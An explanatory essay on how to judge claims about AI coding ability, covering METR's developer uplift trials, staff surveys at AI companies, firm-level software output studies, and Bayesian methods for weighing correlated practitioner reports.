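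The trial tested early-2025 tools with developers who knew their code exceptionally well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying its result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and thought better models might soon speed up the same developers. By late 2026 the tools were several generations old, so the 19% figure is no longer a useful estimate of how AI affects anyone's speed. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed may have lasted longer, since it comes from people as much as from models.

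### Why a slowdown doesn't make the AI a bad programmer

The trial didn't compare the AI with an average programmer, who would probably also struggle with a two-hour issue in a million lines of unfamiliar code. An average programmer might well have slowed the trial's experts down too, because explaining a small job to a newcomer and checking the result can take an expert longer than doing the job alone.

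Suppose a task takes t hours by hand. Handing it to an AI costs c hours of explaining and checking, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person starts again by hand. The expected time is then

time with AI = c + (1 − p) × t

so AI saves time only if p is greater than c/t.

If an expert needs 2 hours by hand, the overhead is 45 minutes and the AI succeeds 30% of the time, the expected time with AI is 2.15 hours, 8% longer than working by hand. A newcomer to the project might need 6 hours by hand. With the same AI and overhead, the newcomer's expected time would be 4.95 hours, or 18% less, though a newcomer would probably need longer to check the work, which would reduce the saving.

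By the same formula, even an AI that never failed would give an uplift of only 2.7x, because the expert would still spend 45 minutes on every task. An AI far better than the average programmer could therefore produce a smaller uplift than many people already claim. A speed-up is also poor evidence that an AI can program by itself, since autocomplete saves typing but cannot finish anything alone.

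Becker and colleagues had some preliminary evidence about what AI could do alone. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix for issues in several of the trial's projects, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. This evidence is much more relevant to forecasting coding ability than the 19% slowdown, and it is more favourable to the AI.

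### A second trial that many developers avoided

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. The trial covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR paid developers $50 an hour this time. The estimates moved towards a speed-up, but both intervals included zero.

| Group | Time with AI, compared with time without | Speed uplift |
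|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Early 2025, developers' later belief | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Early 2025, measured | 19% more (2% more to 39% more) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

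METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true uplift was probably higher. A growing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

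Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. One developer described avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose someone has one task like that and ten ordinary two-hour tasks, which AI shortens by 4%. If they submit only the ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 4%. Over all eleven tasks, AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 21.2, a saving of 47%.

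After the coin flip, some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others let an agent work on one task while they did something else, which made their time hard to record. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends ten minutes on instructions and checking, the task could count as ten minutes or as seventy.

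The change between the two trials is still some evidence. METR believes, partly from conversations with participants, that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, calls the first trial the best evidence available on developer productivity and says it is unlikely to be repeated because AI tools are now so widely used.

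One way around the refusals is to give everybody AI and vary the model. METR tried this in a pilot published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model a little further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

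This design also stops participants from choosing tasks that suit them, but it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. Fable 5 made people 1.8 times as fast at this task if Opus 4.6 had no effect, and 2.7 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast. The result also comes from a single task with a score that anyone can measure, a kind of task agents tend to do well on. On an optimisation task, the easy savings usually come first, so a small lead in the final result can translate into a large lead in hours.

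### Speed uplift and value uplift

Trials have become harder to run, but surveys are still easy. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. Most of the others were researchers, academics, founders or managers. The median respondent said that AI made their work 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording.

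The difference arises because people do different things once they have AI. In a 40-hour week without AI, a programmer might complete ten core tasks of 4 hours each. With AI, each core task takes 3 hours, a speed uplift of 1.33x, and the programmer spends the remaining 10 hours building ten data dashboards. Each dashboard takes 1 hour with AI but would have taken 8 by hand. All of this work would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the programmer can honestly report a speed uplift of 3x. But nobody had built the dashboards before because they weren't worth 8 hours each. If each is worth 0.4 of a core task, the week's work is now worth 14 core tasks instead of 10, a value uplift of 1.4x.

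The 3x figure is therefore correct, but it measures something few forecasters want to know. METR suspects that staff surveys at Anthropic have the same problem, because respondents think of all the tasks they do now, including those they would not have done without AI. Value uplift is closer to what an employer gains, but it is vaguer and harder to estimate. METR designed two of its value questions to give roughly the same answer, but the results differed noticeably.

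It's unclear how far to trust either kind of answer. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. Staff at METR and people they knew responded far more often. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its employees had corrected for the errors found in its first trial, but they might have overcorrected, or their work might have suited AI less well.

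METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions, and could not confirm any of the claims as stated. It could inspect the public work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more described abilities that METR found hard to believe of current agents. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

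A forecaster could try to correct for overstatement by using the first trial, which METR believes is the only study to have collected both self-reports and measurements from the same people. Those developers estimated their uplift at 1.25x, but the measured uplift was 0.84x, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's 3x by 1.5 gives 2x, with a range of 1.7x to 2.4x based on the trial's confidence interval. This correction is crude because it comes from 16 people using older tools, and the factor could easily be larger for people who report larger gains.

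Asking what people would give up for their tools avoids some of these difficulties. The median respondent to METR's survey would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, though METR considers the answers weak evidence, partly because the extra work mostly benefits employers. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the researchers meant it, six people with agents are worth at least ten without, a value uplift of at least 1.67x. That is in line with METR's survey, although the answers to both questions were hypothetical.

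### Staff polls at Anthropic

The largest claims come from people who build AI systems. According to a forum post by wunan, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily estimated their own uplift at a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. The Decoder reports that by March 2026 the median estimate was 4x among 130 employees who had Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

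In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was little evidence for it. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how the survey framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Its surveys on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, so if the missing answer was in one of those, it made up more than 5% of the result.

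METR's report of 5 November 2026 found that progress on Anthropic's benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast, and also covered informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae writes that employees said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast as they would otherwise be. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives 12x as the average, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the company.

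The speedup reported in the polls rose from 2x to about 12x in less than a year. These figures don't form a reliable trend, because the first came from fewer than 20 heavy users and the last from whoever answered on Slack. People also use the newer model for more of the low-effort extra tasks that inflate speed uplift. An increase is believable, since the same organisation kept reporting larger gains with better models, but a sixfold increase is much harder to believe.

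### From faster people to a faster company

If everyone at Anthropic really worked 12 times as fast, and nothing else held the company back, a year's progress would take a month. On the benchmark index, a year's progress took about six months, though the two figures are easier to reconcile than they look.

The employees' reports and the index use different baselines. Employees estimated their gain relative to working without AI, while the index measures Anthropic's pace relative to its pace before October 2025, when many of its staff were already using AI. The index's baseline therefore already includes some of the gain that employees reported.

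The rest of the difference could come from work that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

company speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. With half the work 12 times as fast, the company becomes 1.85 times as fast. With the same half only 4 times as fast, it becomes 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the company couldn't do better than 2x. A doubling in the company's pace is thus compatible with almost any large claim about individuals, and the index can't tell a forecaster whether 4x or 12x is nearer the truth.

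The company figure is uncertain too. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method, and drops to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause it. If the 80% applies to the extra pace, AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast.

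Parts of METR's report are redacted, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". In METR's favour, its team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

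Some people at METR would give a higher estimate for individual researchers. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents. Kwa (2026) argued that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. If half of a researcher's work is something other than coding, and each piece of code needs as much of that other work as before, a coding tool can at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that researchers have found a way to use far more code for each hour of other work, presumably because doing so helps.

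The extra code may not help much, though. A commenter on Kwa's note said they could test many more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. In that case, most of the new code goes into ideas that fail, so the amount of code can multiply without much effect on results. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

### Match the measure to the forecast

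Forecasters need to distinguish between what an AI can do alone, how much it speeds up a person, and how much it speeds up an organisation. The first two can be very different. In OpenAI's October figures, its agents still failed at more than half of research tasks of two to four hours, yet its researchers would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the agents. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* makes a similar distinction between AI systems and human-AI teams, and says there is hardly any good data on the teams.

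All three versions of the question about average programmers concern what the AI can do with no more help than a human would get, so speed uplift is weak evidence for any of them. A rise from 2x to 4x could mean that agents now finish tasks they used to fail, but it could equally mean that checking has become quicker or that people have taken on more dashboard work. For forecasting how fast AI companies will improve their models, the company's pace matters most, and a poll of its staff is a poor substitute for measuring that pace.

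Programmers can still give useful evidence about AI ability if forecasters ask about things they could observe. "How much faster are you?" requires them to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Asking about their last ten tasks works better here too, if the question includes the tasks they kept for themselves. Someone who gave an agent eight of the ten and used five of the results without rewriting them has reported a 63% success rate on tasks they thought suitable for an agent. If the agent would have failed at the other two, its success rate across all ten is 50%.

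## Check reports against records of software output

Software companies keep records that don't depend on a programmer's memory or honesty, as even a careful answer about the last ten tasks does. Version-control systems log every commit and pull request, issue trackers log the tasks a team closes, and release pages list what reached users. These records cover the work of people who never post about AI, and they go back to before AI coding tools arrived, so researchers can compare output before and after.

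If AI makes typical programmers several times as productive, records should show much more finished software. If it mostly makes work for other people, records should show more code but little more finished software. Studies so far have found a lot more code and a much smaller increase in finished software.

The records measure people working with AI inside an organisation, so they are limited evidence about the AI itself. A merged pull request doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote, how many attempts the agent needed or whether anyone wanted the feature.

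Lines of code are the weakest measure. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied two years of code-editor logs from 800 developers, half of them AI users. The AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more. Closed tasks and releases are closer to what an employer pays for, but they depend more on things other than coding.

### More code, but no clear rise in finished tasks

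The broadest evidence from companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, in which Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Their data came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. They counted lines of code, commits and pull requests. They also counted finished work in trackers such as Jira, both issues (single tasks) and epics (whole features or projects).

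The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so those that hadn't yet adopted could be compared with those that had. For example, one firm might start using agents in January and another in July. If commits rise by 35% at the first firm by spring and by 15% at the second, the estimated effect of agents is 20 percentage points. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If firms tend to buy agents just as they begin a big push, the estimate will wrongly include growth caused by the push. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with a firm's growth.

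After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Closed issues and epics rose slightly, but the increases could easily be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Bigger issues could have hidden a real gain, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue. The average predicted time did not change.

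The average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request, and the share of employees who did reviews rose by 14%. The share of pull requests that needed changes nearly doubled, according to UA.News' *Study*, a summary of Ars Technica's coverage.

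These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the agents. If 15% of a firm's engineers wrote three times as much code and the rest wrote the same amount as before, the firm's total would rise by 30%. The result for code is therefore compatible with a few people's reports of 3x. For finished tasks, at most about 6% of engineers could be closing three times as many, unless their colleagues were closing fewer than before.

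### Releases on public GitHub

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed individuals instead of firms. They combined public GitHub activity from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers. By 2026, many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately, and comparing adopters with them could hide part of the effect, so they matched each person who adopted a tool with someone similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier.

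In one study, developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task made 180% more commits, but only 30% more releases.

| What researchers counted | Chen and Stratton: firms after adopting agents | Demirer and colleagues: developers after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1.3x | 17.3x |
| Commits | 1.2x | 2.8x |
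| Pull requests | 1.23x | 2.5x |
| Tasks closed, or projects worked on | No significant change | 1.5x |
| Releases | Not counted | 1.3x |

The figures in the second column are higher partly because they cover only people who used the tools and include the gain from autocomplete, which most companies already had before agents arrived. The effects were also larger for less active developers, who may be more common on public GitHub than in company engineering teams. But in both columns, the gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to finished software.

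More software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also checked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, though barely on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

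### Two companies that merged much more

Studies inside single companies have found larger gains in merged code. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, counted pull requests merged at Microsoft between 5 January and 29 April 2026. They estimated how many requests early adopters of Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI would have merged without these agents, based on engineers who had never used either. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a pretend rollout date in October 2025, they found no effect, which suggests that the adopters weren't already merging more than predicted before the real rollout. All the engineers already had older forms of Copilot, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those.

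The study also shows why output is a poor guide to which AI is better. Engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they didn't. For Claude Code, the increase was 11.4%, although public comparisons at the time generally rated it higher for work agents do on their own. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that people used the two tools for different jobs, or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft's way of working better. They work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

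The largest gain comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same months, is that AI raised the number by 46%. Two other methods put the average gain since adoption at only about 14% to 18%, so the size of AI's effect is quite uncertain.

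The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues had no issue tracker data, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. For the same reason, they couldn't tell whether the company finished twice as many tasks.

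The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown Becker and colleagues found in mature projects, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

Records from one company are also too imprecise to detect the effect of a better model. He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They then ran the same test for August 2025, before any of the three was out, and found an effect just as large. Other models came out that month, including GPT-5, but use of AI was rising so steeply that almost any date would probably have looked like a turning point. A forecaster who credits a rise in merged code to the latest model is probably mistaking growth in AI use for the effect of that model.

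### How a threefold speed-up gets lost

Amdahl's law accounts for part of the missing output. A ten-week project might consist of three weeks of coding and seven of everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing. If coding becomes three times as fast, it takes one week and the project takes eight:

new time = 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 of the old time

A team that did its projects one after another could complete 25% more in a year. Even if coding took no time, each project would still take seven weeks, and the team could complete only 43% more. A programmer who truthfully reports coding three times as fast may therefore work for a company whose output has grown much less than that.

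Slower reviews reduce the gain further. If review took two of the original ten weeks and now takes 49% longer, the project takes about nine weeks and the team completes 11% more work. That is just inside the 12% limit from the 718 firms. The figure is only illustrative, because much of the review time is spent waiting, and engineers can work on something else while they wait.

Demirer and colleagues use a more general model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Their data imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. For one stage, with both inputs set to 1 at the start and given equal weight for illustration, the formula is

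output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The gain shrinks in the same way at the next stage, so a huge increase in lines of code can lead to only a small increase in releases.

Wang (2026), the chief technology officer of Assembled, writes in *Code review bottlenecks* that engineers kept telling him agents had made them much faster, while the company was merging only slightly more pull requests. The median wait for a first review had grown from 3.5 hours to more than 16. The engineers may well have been right about their own part of the work.

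### Exaggeration or hidden ability

A sceptic can argue that the missing output shows the enthusiasts exaggerate. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and a firm-wide rise of 20–30% in code is far less than many users claim. On this view, review takes longer because the code is worse. The near-doubling in requests that needed changes supports this, as does METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half the patches that pass automatic tests.

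Some developers, though, like an AI tool without claiming that it greatly increases their output, so a forecaster who infers a large speedup from their satisfaction is adding a claim they didn't make. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon and found that 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

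The opposing view is that AI has become much better at programming, but review and coordination hide the improvement. The best evidence comes from the company with the doubling target. Its developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it kept up by changing how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, as it should have if most of the extra code had been bad.

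That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who have stopped reading the code are less likely to notice its faults. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers elsewhere seem to be reading less closely too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen for every type of pull request. A company can therefore partly choose how much review limits its output, but if it relaxes review, it may not discover the resulting problems for months.

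Review queues can't be the whole explanation either. Many public GitHub projects have a single author who needs no one's approval, yet the number of releases in those projects rose much less than the amount of code. Those authors still have to decide what is worth building and whether it works. Some of the extra code may also go into dashboards and experiments that nobody would have entered in an issue tracker, so counts of closed tasks wouldn't include it.

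Both explanations are probably partly right. The records rule out the claim that typical engineers at these firms were finishing several times as much work by early 2026, but some of them could still have had a threefold gain in writing code.

### Data that would separate the two

Time to merge would be more informative if researchers separated the time requests spend waiting for review from the time spent repairing them. If requests wait longer for a first review but then pass as easily as before, the company is short of reviewers. If requests go back for changes more often, the code is worse or the reviewers have become stricter. The existing evidence is mixed. Assembled had longer waits and the 718 firms had more requests sent back, but the number of review rounds stayed flat at the company with the doubling target.

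A blind comparison of human and AI changes, like METR's study of maintainers, would show whether the code is worse or the reviewers are stricter. Researchers would then follow the accepted changes for at least six months and count the faults, security holes and emergency repairs traced to each. The results would also provide direct evidence on the issue version of the question.

Companies could also run a trial that varies the number of reviewers instead of the use of AI. Every team would keep its agents, and a random half would get more reviewers. If those teams close many more tasks with no more faults per task, a shortage of reviewers was hiding the agents' real ability. If they close about as many tasks as the other teams, either the agents' code is worth less than its volume suggests or the delay lies somewhere else, such as in deciding what to build. A similar trial could test the automated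 reviewer that Assembled has built to approve low-risk changes.

The most direct check on exaggeration is to compare people's reports with their own records. Sergeyuk and colleagues had both logs and a survey, but they recruited the survey's 62 respondents separately, so they couldn't compare anyone's answers with that person's logs. A company could ask each developer how much faster AI makes them, then look at that developer's accepted changes and closed tasks over the previous two years. If developers who report a 3x speedup have gained no more than those who report 1.2x, their reports are very weak evidence, unless they also have far more good code waiting for review. In that case, the reports are sound and the company's review process is holding back output.

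Until someone collects such data, flat output is much stronger evidence against the job version of the question than against the other two. An AI that could do a programmer's whole job could also do most of the reviewing, which would ease the bottleneck. In March 2026, 80% of the 718 firms used some AI in code review, but UA.News reports that agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments. But some of those firms may have been slow to trust a capable reviewer. The short-task version is only about whether an AI can write a small piece of working code, and a company's output is almost no evidence about that.

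## Combine reports with the benchmark baseline

A practitioner report can raise or lower the probability that a milestone arrives by a certain date, or it can change the forecaster's estimate of the transfer gap, which moves the predicted date. In both cases, the size of the change depends on how likely the forecaster was to see such a report anyway.

### What a report does to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, give it as

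posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

where the prior odds are the odds before the evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it. For a practitioner report,

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing it posted if the hypothesis is true / chance of seeing it posted if the hypothesis is false

Suppose the benchmark baseline gives a 40% chance that an AI system will meet the issue version of the question by the end of 2027. The prior odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A programmer then posts that an agent fixed a hard bug in an old repository. The forecaster thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing a post like this by now if AI is on course to meet the standard, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 1 and the probability to 50%.

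If the chance of seeing the post was 90% either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 40%, even if the story is true and impressive. A forecaster who could have predicted this month's enthusiastic posts last month has no reason to change the forecast after reading them.

The absence of an expected post is also evidence. In the example, the chance of seeing no such post is 10% if the hypothesis is true and 40% if it is false. Seeing none would therefore give a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and cut the probability of the hypothesis from 40% to 14%. Someone who raises their estimate after every post but never lowers it when an expected post fails to appear will drift towards certainty regardless of what the AI can do.

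The ratio has to reflect how likely someone was to post the report, because the same true statement can support very different conclusions depending on why someone made it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses the example of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they picked those three flips in advance, there is an 89% chance that the coin favours heads. If they always name three heads whenever there are at least three, the chance is only 59%. If they always name every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%. A vendor that selects an agent's best results resembles the person who always names three heads.

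For striking demonstrations, the ratio depends heavily on how many people are trying. Suppose a feat succeeds in 1 of every 100 attempts if AI has reached a given level and in 1 of every 1,000 if it hasn't, and that 1 in 10 successes becomes public.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one public success if AI has reached the level | Chance if it hasn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 |
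| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.0 |

Reliability differs tenfold between the two hypotheses, yet once 100,000 people have tried, the existence of a public success is no evidence at all.

The chance of seeing a report if the hypothesis is false is harder to estimate than the chance if it is true, but old posts can help. A forecaster can search the same forum for similar claims from a year when no system came close to the standard. If people made such claims every month in 2023, the chance is near 100% and the ratio can't be much above 1. It is safer to write down both chances before reading the replies, because a vivid story makes it hard to remember what one would have expected before reading it.

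### Correlated reports

Ten reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise the probability from 40% to 97.5%. According to Orloff and Bloom, the ratios can be multiplied like this only if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that for someone who already knew whether the hypothesis was true, seeing one report wouldn't change the chance of seeing another.

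Posts about AI coding rarely meet that condition. Ten people who praise an agent in the same week are often using the same new model in the same harness. Some have read each other's posts or are repeating one demonstration. Platforms that promote a popular post tend to show readers similar ones, and a company may have given several writers early access. Complaints can share a cause too, as when faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

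A simple discount comes from survey statistics, which has the same problem when people in one school or clinic resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between any two reports, n reports count as

effective number of reports = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many extra students a trial needs when it assigns students in whole groups. With ρ at 0.5, ten reports count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. This multiplies the odds by 1.5^1.8, or about 2.1, and raises the probability from 40% to 58%.

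| Correlation between reports | 10 reports count as | Probability after 10 reports | Probability after 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 97.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 85% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 74% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 58% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 52% | 53% |

The effective number of reports never exceeds 1/ρ, however many arrive. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand posts are worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a more general version of this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

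This discount is a rule of thumb. It is exact for measurements with normally distributed, equally correlated errors, but whether someone posts is a yes-or-no outcome, and some pairs of posts are much more alike than others. The value of ρ is also a guess. Most correlations in cluster-randomised trials lie between 0 and 0.2. Posts about a single release are probably more alike than students in a seminar group, so 0.5 seems a reasonable starting value for them, but it would be too high for reports from different years about different models.

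Because of this limit, it helps to look for varied reports. Twelve reports on one release, with a correlation of 0.5, count as 1.8 and give 58%. Twelve reports in four unrelated groups of three, with the same correlation inside each group, count as 6 and give 88%. When the reports in each group are nearly identical, the effective number approaches the number of groups. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients who share a clinic. A forecaster with little time can count groups instead of reports.

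When the overlap is visible, it is better to remove it directly. Suppose two reviewers watched the same demonstration, which has a ratio of 3, and each also ran a private trial with a ratio of 1.5. Each reviewer's opinion then has a ratio of 4.5, and multiplying the two gives about 20. But the demonstration should count only once, so the correct ratio is 3 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 6.75. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this situation for experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information.

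### Reports as evidence about the transfer gap

For a question about dates, it is often more natural to ask what reports imply about the transfer gap. The baseline assumed a gap of 3, so that the horizon in ordinary work is a third of the benchmark horizon. Suppose a good set of reports persuades the forecaster that it is really half. With a 131-day doubling time, the date for tasks of a working month moves forward by

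131 × log2(3/2) = 77 days

which takes it from January 2028 to late October 2027. Believing that AI is 50% better at real work than previously thought is a large change of opinion, but it moves the date by only two and a half months, because the trend covers the same distance in that time.

The two routes should roughly agree, so comparing them helps catch mistakes. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the date is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 300 days, bringing the date forward by 77 days raises a 40% probability to 50%, which matches the effect of the single report with a ratio of 1.5. Treating ten similar posts as independent would raise the probability from 40% to 97.5%. That is equivalent to bringing the date forward by about 660 days, so it implies that the posts show AI to be nearly two years ahead of the baseline.

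Evidence about the slope has a larger effect, which grows with the distance to the target. Changing the doubling time from 131 days to 89, while keeping the gap at 3, makes the working-month date about 225 days earlier.

A single report can't establish the rate of improvement, because one result is compatible with any rate. Two measurements made the same way a year apart give some evidence of it. If the gap was 3 last year and is 2 now, the horizon in ordinary work has been catching up with the benchmark, doubling about every 108 days instead of every 131. If that continued, the horizon would reach a working month about 107 days sooner than if the gap stayed at 2. A gap that had been 2 all along would justify only the 77-day change.

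Even the size of the gap is hard to estimate from individual results. With a 12-hour benchmark horizon and a success curve as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, an agent would complete 46% of eight-hour tasks if the gap were 2 and 40% if it were 3. One success on a task chosen in advance therefore favours the smaller gap by a ratio of 1.14. A forecaster would need to record about 340 tasks of that length to expect a combined ratio of 10. Company logs can supply that many, but a collection of blog posts can't, especially after discounting for correlated reports.

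### Formal methods for biased evidence

Medical researchers often combine studies of uneven quality, using more careful methods than a single discount. In bias-adjusted meta-analysis, the analyst estimates the likely size and direction of each study's bias before averaging the results. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, first write down the exact question they want to answer and an idealised version of each study. Internal bias is the difference between the real study and its idealised version, and comes from flaws in how the researchers carried out the study. External bias is the difference between the idealised study and the target question, and comes from studying somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes.

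Several assessors then mark a range for each bias that they consider twice as likely to contain the truth as not. They should do this without being influenced by the study's result. For each study,

adjusted estimate = estimate − expected bias

adjusted variance = variance from chance + variance of the bias

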